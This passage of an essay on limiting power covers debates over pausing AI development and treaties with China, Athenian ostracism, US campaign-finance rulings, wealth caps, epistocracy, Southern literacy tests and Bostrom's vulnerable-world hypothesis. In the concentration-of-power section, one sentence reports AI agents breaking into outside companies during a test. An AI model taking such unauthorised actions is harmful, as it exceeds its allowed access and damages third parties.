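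Amodei shares the concern. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down at home while using other means to hold China back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

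The size of that advantage determines how long the plan can work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One wait of 60 to 90 days would fit within that time, but several in a row might not. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, so slowing down in America alone can't be enough. Lifland would pause AI research immediately to show China that America is serious, then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

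Under an agreement with China, it would be hard to approve further development. A domestic regulator can read a company's confidential safety evidence without passing it to competitors, but Carlsmith argues that no inspector would be neutral enough to do this between hostile countries. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its best methods to a body with Chinese staff, and those methods could end up in a secret Chinese project. A complete ban avoids this problem because it leaves no development to approve. A ban is therefore simpler to agree on than a system of permits, but much harder to end.

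Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up America's lead. Whether that is too much to give up depends on how likely the lead is to end in a good outcome. If the risk of extinction is 50%, as in Carlsmith's race, the lead is worth far less than it appears, but if the risk is 1%, Sacks has the better argument.

### Progress stored up during a pause

While a limit is in force, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep improving algorithms. When the limit ends, developers could use all of this at once, and AI could advance in months as much as it otherwise would have in years. People in the field call this unused potential an "overhang". McAleese lists a hardware overhang among the things that could make AI more dangerous, and Carlsmith worries that society would have no time to adapt to the sudden change.

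If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year during a five-year ban, the same chips would be 243 times as effective for training by the end. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, and a country that broke the research ban would gain the most.

The treaty is less strict about chips, since it lets factories keep making them under supervision. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country could therefore break out quickly, but they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspectors to notice a breach in time. If the chips and factories were destroyed, such a country would need perhaps a decade to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI.

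Carlsmith would have developers show at each new level of ability that they could safely move to the next, rather than have one long pause followed by a free race. The limit would then never end all at once. Amodei's waiting period works in a similar way and lets only a few months of progress build up. The objection is therefore much more serious for a ban with a fixed end date than for a limit that governments relax in stages.

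### Concentration of power

Howard's deeper objection, beyond enforcement, was that government licensing of powerful models' development would give a few companies full access to them and leave everyone else dependent on those companies. Someone with full access to a model can do far more than someone who uses it through a restricted service. New competitors would need permission from a board that the existing companies might come to control. Howard feared that these companies could become more powerful than any state, and preferred open publication of models and regulation of risky uses, such as AI in medicine.

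Part of this prediction has come true. By late 2026, only vetted customers could use the strongest hacking abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and officials helped choose some of those customers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies during a test, before rules that cover only finished products would have applied. The break-ins are evidence against Howard's other claim, that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it.

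Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the same institute as Scher, address the worry about state power in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would add little to their power, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their ban would also apply to governments, so no state would have a superintelligence that its citizens were forbidden to build. They think the ban need not intrude on ordinary life as long as advanced AI requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

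This answers Howard's main point well, because nobody can monopolise a model that nobody is allowed to train. It works less well for Amodei's plan, under which companies would keep developing stronger models and using them internally before the public could. It also leaves largely open who would control the ban. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They consider the alternative worse because, without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

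Carlsmith is less sure that the comparison favours a treaty. Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. America's aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft but does not build them. Between countries there is no neutral authority, so the job may go to one dominant state or to a single international project that also develops the AI. The body in charge would need enough power to restrain both the United States and China, and other countries would have little protection if it abused that power.

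The draft treaty's council would begin with only those two states. An Indian or Brazilian company that wanted to train a larger model would need two foreign governments to change the rules, and both might prefer fewer competitors. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving the restrictions an end date. The council would then have to justify each renewal, and the limits would lapse if it could not agree.

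## Limits on the most powerful citizens: ostracism, campaign money and wealth

In the fifth century BC, the citizens of Athens could vote to exile a man for ten years because they thought he had become too powerful, even if he had broken no law. Many modern democracies instead limit how much money people can give to politicians, and some philosophers want to limit how much anyone can own.

### Ostracism in Athens

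Every winter, the Athenian assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism that year, without officially naming anyone. If a majority voted yes, a second vote followed about two months later in the marketplace. Each citizen handed in a piece of broken pottery, an *ostrakon*, with a name scratched on it. Officials sorted the pieces by name, and the man with the largest pile had ten days to leave Athens.

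The result counted only if the vote reached 6,000, but ancient writers disagree about what that meant. Plutarch describes 6,000 votes in total, while a fragment of the historian Philochorus has 6,000 against one man. Historians generally prefer Plutarch's version. Under his version, exile would have been much easier, since a man could be exiled with 2,000 votes against him if the other 4,000 were spread over many names.

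The exile kept his property and citizenship, and could live abroad on the income from his land. He faced death if he came back early without permission, but the assembly could recall him, as it did with Aristides and Xanthippus when Persia was about to invade.

The citizens as a whole imposed ostracism, without charging the man with any offence or giving him a chance to defend himself. Athens also used exile as an ordinary penalty for specific acts, such as killing someone by accident or trying to subvert the democracy, as *Democracy, Exile, and Revocation* explains. Ostracism did not depend on such acts, so in principle it was a limit on power, though voters could have any reason they liked. Surviving ballots call one man "the traitor" and another "the adulterer", and a few name hunger instead of a person.

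### Aristotle on outstanding citizens

Aristotle discussed the practice a century later in the third book of the *Politics*. He thought laws suited people who were roughly equal in birth and ability. If one citizen far surpassed everyone else in virtue and political ability, he argued, treating him as an equal would be unjust to him, and laws made for the others would not fit him.

Aristotle then tells a story about Periander, the ruler of Corinth, whom another ruler, Thrasybulus, sent a messenger to ask for advice. Periander said nothing, but cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. The messenger didn't understand, but Thrasybulus realised that he should get rid of the leading men. Aristotle adds that democracies do the same when they ostracise people, as do great powers when they humble their strongest allies. He compares this to a painter who won't give a figure a foot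 that is out of proportion, however beautiful, and a chorus master who won't include someone who sings louder or better than everyone else.

Aristotle saw "a kind of political justice" in ostracizing a person whose superiority everybody acknowledged. But he thought it better to design a constitution that never needed this remedy, and he complained that cities had used ostracism to serve factions instead of the common good. He also doubted that ostracism could be right in the best state if the person stood out for virtue and not for wealth or popularity. He thought the citizens could not reasonably expel such a man or rule him, which would be like claiming to rule over Zeus, so they should obey him willingly and make him king for life.

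This choice between removing a person and obeying him assumes that everyone can recognise outstanding virtue and trust it to last. Aristotle offers no test for whether someone has such virtue or will keep it. A city much more often faces someone who is certainly powerful but only possibly good. In that case, Aristotle's first suggestion, to arrange things so that nobody gets so far ahead, is more useful than exiling the person or making him king.

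### What ostracism achieved

The first men the Athenians ostracised, from 487 BC, had ties to the family of tyrants who had ruled the city a generation earlier. One of those tyrants had recently returned with a Persian invasion force, so the Athenians had reason to fear that tyranny would be restored. Later votes seem to have settled disputes over policy. In 443 BC, the citizens ostracised Thucydides, son of Melesias (not the historian), who led the opposition to Pericles and his expensive building programme.

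Before the democracy, aristocrats had driven their rivals out of the city by force. *Ostracism and Democracy* (Malkopoulou) describes ostracism as both a continuation of this practice and a break with it, because the people took over the power to expel. *Exile, Ostracism, and Democracy* (Forsdyke, 2009) argues that the institution was mainly symbolic. Its rare use fits this view, since historians know of only a dozen or so ostracisms in about 70 years, although the assembly voted every year on whether to hold one. But the threat may still have made ambitious men careful, and the surviving evidence can't show how often it did.

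Ostracism was open to manipulation. Archaeologists found 190 pieces of pottery in a well beside the Acropolis, all bearing the name of the general Themistocles but written by only about 14 people. Somebody had probably prepared them to hand out to voters, though they might have been for sale to people who could not write. In about 416 BC, the politician Hyperbolus urged the people to ostracise either Nicias or Alcibiades, his two main rivals. The two joined forces and had him exiled instead. According to Plutarch, this so disgusted the Athenians that they never used the procedure again.

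Such a limit can also discourage the people a city needs. Syracuse, in Sicily, copied ostracism in 454 BC, writing names on olive leaves instead of pottery. The historian Diodorus reports that its most capable citizens withdrew from public life for fear of exile, leaving politics to worse men, and the city soon abolished the law.

Ostracism was also no help against a group. Oligarchs overthrew the Athenian democracy in 411 BC and again in 404 BC, and neither coup depended on one man. By then, Athenians had begun to rely on a lawsuit that any citizen could bring against someone who proposed an illegal decree. Historians disagree about whether this lawsuit replaced ostracism, but unlike ostracism, it required an accusation, a trial and something the accused had done.

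### Buckley v. Valeo

Modern limits on political money let powerful people stay in the country but restrict one way they can use their power. After the Watergate scandal, the US Congress barred anyone from giving more than $1,000 to a candidate for any one election, or more than $25,000 a year in total. It also barred anyone from spending more than $1,000 a year on calling for a particular candidate's election or defeat, even without consulting a campaign. Finally, it capped what each campaign could spend and how much of their own money candidates could use.

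In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on campaign contributions and struck down the limits on campaign spending. The justices held that a spending cap limits how much a person can say, because nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money. The $1,000 spending limit, for example, would have made it a crime to buy a quarter-page advertisement for a candidate in a big newspaper. They held that a cap on contributions restricts speech much less, because a contribution mainly signals support, and a small one does that almost as well as a large one.

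The justices also thought that gifts to candidates carry more risk of corruption than independent spending. A candidate who needs a large donation may promise something in return. Someone who buys advertisements without consulting the candidate has less to bargain with, and the advertisements may even hurt the campaign. Candidates who spend their own money depend less on donors, so the justices let rich candidates spend as much of it as they liked.

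Defenders of the law also argued that the limits would give citizens more equal influence over elections. The justices replied that restricting some people's speech to strengthen other people's was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that protects free speech. Much of the later disagreement is about whether elections are meant to share power equally. If they are, a person who can pay to reach every household has more than a fair share. The opposing view treats an election as a debate, in which voters can hear far more from one side and still decide for themselves.

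The appeals judge J. Skelly Wright, an early critic, wrote in *Politics and the Constitution* that the justices had treated money as if it were speech. Other democracies have taken the second view of elections. In 2004, Canada's highest court upheld limits on advertising by outside groups, partly because the limits stopped the wealthy from drowning out everyone else.

The American cap on campaign gifts doesn't depend on a donor's conduct. Its opponents argued that most large donors want nothing improper. The Supreme Court assumed this was true, but said that suspect gifts are hard to identify and that Congress could remove the opportunity for abuse. In that respect the cap resembles ostracism, though it is far milder, applies the same amount to everyone, and is set by a general law that courts can review. The members of Congress who set it were also setting rules for their own challengers,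 but the justices found no evidence that it favoured incumbents, who tend to attract more of the large gifts.

### American campaign law in 2026

Later rulings removed many of the limits that *Buckley* had left in place. In 2010, *Citizens United* let corporations and unions spend without limit on independent campaigning. An appeals court then used the same reasoning to lift limits on donations to groups that campaign independently, which became known as super PACs. OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) describes two more rulings. In 2011, the justices struck down an Arizona scheme that gave public money to candidates with less funding, so a state could not try to equalise spending even by helping the weaker side. In 2014, they ended the cap on one person's total donations, which *Buckley* had allowed.

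In the latest decision, *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (June 30, 2026), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. Those limits had reached about $4.1 million for a Senate race. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that only preventing the exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of such an exchange, can justify limits on campaign money. Under this standard, gaining influence over a politician or easier access to one does not count as corruption.

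In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that a donor may give a candidate only $7,000 but could now give a party as much as half a million dollars to pay that candidate's bills. Kavanaugh answered that a donor may not direct a gift to a party towards a particular candidate, that parties must publish what they receive, and that most states let parties coordinate freely with candidates and there is no evidence that this has led to corruption. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a donor who merely expects the party to pass the money on breaks no rule, so investigators may have little to find.

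An American can therefore give only a few thousand dollars to a candidate but any amount to a super PAC, and can spend any amount on independent advertisements. In 2024, nearly 75% of voters in Maine approved a law limiting gifts to super PACs, according to *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al* by Campaign Legal Center, which is helping to defend the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine described the limit as $5,000 a year to any one group for independent spending on state and local races. The judge blocked the law in July 2025 because *Citizens United* ruled out such limits (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine’s New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*). An appeals court in Boston heard the case a year later (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). The people most affected by a limit usually object to it, but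 here a constitutional right was the obstacle to a limit that a large majority wanted.

By August 28, 2026, 170 billionaire families had spent more than $1.7 billion on that year's congressional elections, according to Welch (2026) in *Billionaires Buying Elections*, published by a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. The total for the whole 2022 election cycle was about $1 billion. Lake (2026) reports in *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* that nearly 80% of the money from billionaires supported Republicans.

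The effect of the money is harder to determine. The candidate who spends more wins up to 90% of the time, but strategists in both parties told Lake that donors mostly back people who are already likely to win. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt tried to separate the two effects by studying repeat congressional races between the same two candidates, whose personal strengths stayed roughly constant. He found that changes in spending made very little difference to the vote. But donations have uses besides winning votes, and a donor who backs a candidate certain to win may hope that the candidate, once in office, will be grateful and listen.

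### The case for a maximum fortune

Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher at Utrecht University, wants to limit wealth itself. In *Having Too Much* (2017), Robeyns argues that nobody should have more than they need for a fully flourishing life. Robeyns named this view "limitarianism" and presents it as a partial theory of justice for the world as it is, leaving open how to divide wealth below the limit.

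The democratic argument for a limit on wealth is that very rich people can turn money into political power, and that this is incompatible with political equality. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, Robeyns describes four ways they can do this. They can pay for campaigns in return for favourable votes. They can act as gatekeepers, because a politician without wealthy backers may never become a serious candidate. They can shape opinion through newspapers and research institutes. And they can threaten to move their investments elsewhere if a government adopts policies they dislike.

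The argument from unmet needs would apply even if money had no influence on politics. Surplus money adds nothing, or nothing of much moral weight, to its owner's flourishing, while other people lack food or medical care. Using it to meet their needs does a great deal of good while barely affecting the owner's flourishing. The argument depends on there being extreme poverty, other serious deprivation, or an urgent shared problem that money could help to solve, such as climate change. If all of these disappeared, the argument would no longer apply, but the democratic argument still would.

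In *Limitarianism* (2024), Robeyns suggests two limits on personal wealth. Governments should arrange taxes, wages and inheritance so that nobody has more than the political limit of about 10 million dollars, pounds or euros. People should voluntarily keep to the ethical limit, which is about 1 million in a country with good public services and pensions. Robeyns treats both as rough guides that would vary between countries. Neither depends on how the owner got the money or has used it. The political limit is therefore based only on capacity, as ostracism was, but it applies to everyone above a published line and leaves them free to stay and take part in politics.

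### Evidence that wealth buys influence

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated the views of people with middle incomes and of people at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded which side major interest groups took and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

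The views of middle-income and affluent people were each related to what the government did when considered separately. But when Gilens and Page put all their variables into one statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero, at 0.03 compared with 0.76 for affluent opinion on the same scale. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

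The two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell from the model whose opinion mattered. The correlation between their views was 0.78, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. Omar Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data and found that it could greatly underestimate the influence of people with middle incomes. The model also explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes.

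Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of affluent and middle-income people took opposite sides on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and the average gap between them was about 11 percentage points. The affluent got their way in 53% of these cases and the middle in 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This makes it hard to call the United States an oligarchy based on the original study, as many news reports did. It is weaker evidence of political equality, because if policy followed majority opinion, the middle should have won most of those 185 disputes, not half. American government also makes any change difficult, so whichever group opposed a change had an advantage. Gilens had earlier found in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that when the two groups' views were more than ten points apart, policy followed the views of the affluent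 and was almost unrelated to those of the middle.

Neither side of this debate measured the influence of the people Robeyns has in mind. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is comfortable but far below the political limit. Surveys rarely reach multimillionaires, but Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, with a median fortune of $7.5 million. Nearly half had recently contacted a congressional office, and as a group they supported government spending on jobs and welfare much less than the general public did. This suggests that they would use influence differently from other people, but it doesn't show how much influence they have.

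A field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) gives firmer evidence about access. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Each request described the supporters, at random, as either constituents or campaign donors. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when they expected donors. Since only the description differed, the prospect of meeting donors must have caused the difference. Under the 2026 ruling, Congress may not use this kind of advantage as a reason to limit donations.

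### Objections and replies

A limit on wealth might reduce the total to be shared. Someone who can keep nothing above 10 million has little financial reason to go on building a business after reaching it. Economists have studied a similar problem for taxes on high incomes. Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez (2011) used this formula for the top rate that raises the most revenue:

best rate = 1 ÷ (1 + a × e)

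Here a describes how thinly incomes are spread at the top, and a lower value means more very large incomes. The number e measures how strongly people's reported income responds to the share they can keep. With their values for the United States, 1.5 and 0.25, the best rate is about 73%. A rate of 100% would raise less revenue, because people would have no reason to earn or report any more income.

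Robeyns can accept this for the argument from unmet needs, which supports whatever tax rate raises the most money for people in need, even if some fortunes stay above the line. The democratic argument supports a stricter limit, because a fortune can be politically dangerous even if taxing it away raises nothing. A government would therefore have to decide how much revenue to give up for political equality.

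Others object that people are entitled to what they have earned. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a million basketball fans who each gladly pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, and it is hard to see whom this has wronged. Robeyns replies that nobody makes a fortune alone, because every fortune depends on luck, inherited advantages, and roads, courts and scientific knowledge that other people paid for. This is a good answer to the claim that the rich deserve all they have, but it only partly answers Nozick, whose point is about free choice rather than desert. The democratic argument is a better reply to him, because the fans agreed to pay for a basketball game, not to give Chamberlain more say over their laws.

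Milton Friedman made a different case for large fortunes in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that dissenters need money, and that a few rich people with unusual opinions can supply it, as Friedrich Engels did for Karl Marx. Without such patrons, unpopular causes might have to depend on the government they oppose. A limit of 10 million would weaken this source of support but not end it, since several people with fortunes below the limit could still found a magazine together. But they could also pool their money to dominate an election, and the limit would not apply to the funds of large companies.

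The most direct alternative is to leave fortunes alone and keep them out of politics through limits on donations, public funding of campaigns and stricter rules on lobbying. This would restrict only the harmful use of money, so it seems preferable if it works. Robeyns doubts that it can work well enough, because much of the influence of wealth is informal. A cap on campaign spending doesn't prevent friendships with ministers or threats to close a factory. The limits that Congress passed in 1974 also exempted the press, so a rich person could have avoided them by buying a newspaper.

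In the United States, the courts have also blocked many of these measures. Families who put an average of $10 million each into the 2026 elections spent as much as Robeyns would let one person own, and Congress could not have stopped them by capping independent spending. It could try to tax their wealth instead, but lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows that. A legislature would also have to pass the tax while donors could still spend against it. In countries such as Canada, where courts accept equality as a reason to limit spending, it makes sense to try spending limits first.

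The philosopher Dean Machin (2013) suggested letting the super-rich choose between paying a 100% tax on everything above a threshold and keeping the money but giving up some of their political rights. This accommodates people who want to be rich but have no interest in power. It would do little about the informal influence that worries Robeyns, because a newspaper owner who had given up the right to donate could still call the paper's editor.

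## Limits on voters judged less competent, and on everyone

Some proposed restrictions apply to people with little power, unlike ostracism and limits on wealth, which apply to people with unusual power. Some philosophers would give less political power to citizens who know little about politics. Nick Bostrom has examined putting everyone under constant surveillance, in case one person in a million would use a new invention to destroy a city.

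### Mill's extra votes

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that nearly every adult should have a vote but that better-educated people should have more than one. Most voters would be manual labourers, and Mill feared that they might know too little to choose well and might pass "class legislation", laws that served their own class at everyone else's expense.

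Mill thought people should follow their own judgement in private matters, even if their neighbours are much wiser. But government is a shared concern, so when two people disagree about it, one has to give way. Mill thought it worse for the wiser person to yield to the more ignorant one than the reverse. He also saw a great difference between having a smaller say and having none. Anyone would feel insulted at being counted as nobody, but people accept all the time that others understand a subject better than they do.

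Mill wanted to base extra votes on education. He accepted property as a basis only as a stopgap, because he thought wealth depends more on luck than on merit. Until the country had a reliable way to test education directly, he would go by occupation, assuming that a banker uses his mind more than a shopkeeper does, and a foreman more than a labourer. Someone who had done the more demanding work for about three years might get two or more votes, as might university graduates and members of the professions. A poor labourer could earn the same privilege by passing a voluntary examination. Because the educated could also pass laws that favoured their own class, Mill limited their extra votes so that they could never outvote the rest of the community. In a town of 900 labourers and 100 graduates, for example, a graduate could have at most nine votes.

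Mill's plan would have denied the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, and to anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years. Applicants would copy an English sentence and do a sum in front of the registrar, in public and under fixed rules. He would have liked to test history and geography too, but he expected officials to cheat. He thought it better to give the vote to everybody or to nobody than to let a public officer decide case by case.

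Britain had a version of plural voting until 1950, in which graduates could vote for special university seats as well as at home. Jason Brennan, the best-known modern defender of giving informed citizens more power, calls giving graduates an extra vote a stupid idea. In *Epistocracy*, an interview for the news site Vox (Illing, 2018), he said that graduates do know more about politics than other people, but not because they went to university.

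### Brennan's right to competent government

Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, favours epistocracy, a system in which political power depends partly on knowledge. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that citizens have a right to competent government just as defendants have a right to a fair trial.

The comparison with trials comes from an earlier article, *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, in which Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. The first ignores the evidence, the second relies on a conspiracy theory, and the third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that no government should enforce these verdicts, even if one of them happens to be correct. The same jury's good judgment in other cases would not help the defendant.

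Brennan derives the competence principle from this. Under this principle, it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable group, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. Voters choose governments that can start wars and deepen recessions, and the people who voted the other way have to live with the results. Brennan therefore holds voters to the same standard as jurors. He sees a vote as a small share of power over other people, and thinks nobody has a basic right to such power.

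Brennan doesn't think ignorant voters are stupid. In a 2016 Los Angeles Times article, he compares learning about politics to studying for a prize. Many people would learn basic economics for $10 million, but few would do it for a one in 100 million chance of winning it, which is worth ten cents on average. A single vote is about as unlikely to decide an election, so most people have little incentive to study the issues, and better schools would not change that.

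Epistocracy could take several forms. A government could give extra votes to citizens who pass a test, or let only those citizens vote. It could choose 10,000 people at random before each election and let them vote after some training. It could also keep ordinary elections but let a panel of experts veto bad laws. In all of these systems, Brennan would keep a bill of rights, independent courts and widely shared power.

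In the version he now prefers, everyone votes, answers a short quiz on politics, and gives details such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been well informed. Suppose 40% of young women on low incomes support a new tax, but 60% of those who do well on the quiz support it. The statisticians would count the whole group as 60% in favour, and adjust every other group's votes in the same way.

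This keeps a disadvantaged group from losing influence when fewer of its members pass the quiz. But it assumes that the well-informed members differ from the others only in what they know. If they also tend to have safer jobs or more free time, the estimate will partly reflect those advantages.

The comparison with juries is strongest for a voter who chooses at random or out of racism. It is a weaker argument for an exam, because Brennan's jurors had already decided a case badly, while an exam excludes people for what they might do. A dismissed juror also loses very little, since the trial was about somebody else, whereas a citizen who loses the vote still has to obey the government and pay its taxes.

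### Estlund on experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund accepts more of this argument than most defenders of democracy do, agreeing that some political decisions are better than others and that some citizens are better at making them. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan sums up the objection as "You may know better, but who made you boss?" A nutritionist, for example, may know exactly what you should eat but have no authority to make you eat it.

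Brennan answers that he only needs to show that incompetent people should not be in charge of others, not that experts should be. This argument works better for an exam that removes voters than for Mill's plan, which gives some people extra power because of what they know. But even with an exam, if a third of citizens fail, the other two-thirds govern them, and those who failed can still ask who made the others boss.

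In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund holds that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject, and that even a mistaken person can be reasonable. He grants that a well-educated population will tend to govern itself more wisely, but this doesn't mean that the educated part of a population would govern more wisely than the whole. For example, if the people who sought an education were more racist than everyone else and stayed that way after getting it, their prejudice might cancel out the benefit of what they had learned.

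He calls this the demographic objection. It holds as long as a reasonable person could suspect that educated voters are biased, even without proof. A test of political knowledge would not settle the matter because it doesn't measure bias.

The choice of questions can be just as controversial. If one candidate would help the economy but weaken civil liberties, and the other would do the reverse, an exam on economics favours voters who understand the economic side of the choice. An exam would also fail a woman who knows nothing about the candidates but sensibly follows a well-informed sister's advice.

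Brennan replies that every democracy already has a crude competence test, a minimum voting age. It excludes some thoughtful 17-year-olds and admits many foolish adults. One could also suspect adults of bias, since they can leave their debts to their children. Most people still accept the age limit. He thinks a good exam would be about as unjust as the age limit, and less unjust than letting incompetent people decide. Anyone who failed could study and try again.

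But a voting age leaves officials almost nothing to decide, and nearly everyone it excludes gets the vote within a few years. An exam might exclude the same people all their lives. Brennan accepts that disadvantaged groups might fail more often, and compares this to the rule that surgeons need medical degrees. If fewer people from poor families become surgeons, he argues, the injustice lies in their upbringing and not in the rule. But poor families still benefit from competent surgeons, whereas people who lose the vote also lose a way to make politicians improve their schools. Mill himself argued that rulers have to consider the wishes of voters but can choose whether to consider anyone else's.

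A later article, *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, adds that taking the vote from people judged incompetent would devalue them in public debate. Privileged groups already tend to avoid engaging with others, and this would probably make them engage even less. The remaining voters could then know less about the lives of the people they governed, which would weaken the case for trusting the voters' judgement.

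### Literacy tests in the American South

The United States tried competence tests for decades. In 1869, Congress considered banning literacy tests as part of the Fifteenth Amendment, according to *A Mockery in the Name of a Barrier*, a history of the debates. The final text forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race but did not mention tests. Southern states then used tests to keep Black citizens from voting, despite the amendment.

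Alabama's 1901 constitution is a clear example. The commentator David Pepper lists its barriers to voting, including a literacy test, a poll tax that built up from year to year, and a vague character test. Exemptions protected white voters. When Jackson Giles, a Black resident of Montgomery, challenged the system, the Supreme Court refused in 1903 to order officials to register him. The justices told him to seek help from the people of Alabama or from the political branches of the federal government, whose politicians he could not vote for.

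Local registrars decided who passed the tests. In *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), the Supreme Court described how they often excused white applicants from the tests, gave them easy versions, or helped them with the answers. Black applicants typically had to pass difficult versions without help or any mistakes. In one Mississippi county, the registrar rejected six Black applicants with university degrees. In Louisiana, a registrar accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's interpretation of the state constitution.

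The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in places where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in the 1964 election. The US Commission on Civil Rights published registration figures in 1968.

| State | Black adults registered before the Act | Black adults registered by 1967 | White adults registered before the Act | White adults registered by 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
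| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 69.9% | 91.5% |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 69.2% | 89.6% |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 93.1% |

The end of the tests was one of several causes of the rise in registration. The Act also sent federal officials to register voters in some counties, and civil rights groups ran registration drives. Before 1965, violence and the fear of losing a job had kept many Black citizens from applying. But the share of Black adults in Mississippi who were fit to vote cannot have grown ninefold in about two years, so the old system was not measuring competence.

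Brennan agrees that the tests were racist. In Wisconsin Public Radio's interview *Georgetown Philosopher*, he says he objects not to testing itself but to how it was done by registrars, who tested only some people and let others vote who would have failed. On this view, a government could correct the fault by giving everyone the same questions and marking them the same way.

Honestly run literacy tests would have prevented the worst abuses, but not all of the harm. In 1890, more than two-thirds of Black adults in the states concerned could not read or write, compared with fewer than a quarter of white adults. Slavery and poor schools had caused most of that difference, so an honest test would still have excluded Black citizens at a much higher rate. In 1969, the Supreme Court refused to let a North Carolina county bring back its literacy test because the county had given Black children worse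 schools for years, and even an impartial test would have continued that injustice.

Brennan's other safeguard, which he suggested to Illing, is for the government to pay about 500 randomly chosen citizens to meet and decide what the quiz should cover. He expects them to do this well even if many could not answer the questions, just as a ten-year-old can describe a good husband or wife without being ready to choose one. Random selection would make it harder for a party to write a quiz that favoured its own voters.

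Brennan's preferred system would not settle who does the statistics. Somebody has to decide which personal details to include and how much to adjust each group's votes, and in a close election these choices could determine the winner. Few citizens could check a statistical model, whereas anyone could watch Mill's registrar give a voter a sentence to copy and a sum to do. A losing party would therefore have good reason to distrust the model.

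Brennan admits that parties would try to abuse any such system and that nobody knows whether it would work better than democracy. He expects it to work best in countries with little corruption, such as Denmark, although he thinks countries with worse governments need it more. In an essay on the book, summarized on a blog hosted by Reason, the legal scholar Ilya Somin shares many of Brennan's worries about ignorant voters but doubts that anyone knows enough to make epistocracy work well.

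Brennan therefore proposes a trial in one American state. A trial would produce evidence that the argument now lacks, but if the state used a voting exam, only people who had passed could vote to end the trial. A safer trial would expire on a fixed date unless a majority of all adults, including those who had failed the exam, voted to renew it.

### An urn of inventions

Epistocracy would restrict people who fail a test. Bostrom considers a danger that would come from people whom no existing test can distinguish from everyone else.

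In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

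In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have to tell them why. A government could close every physics department, but some of the students it sent home would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, perhaps for ransom or to see what would happen.

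The hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

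- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

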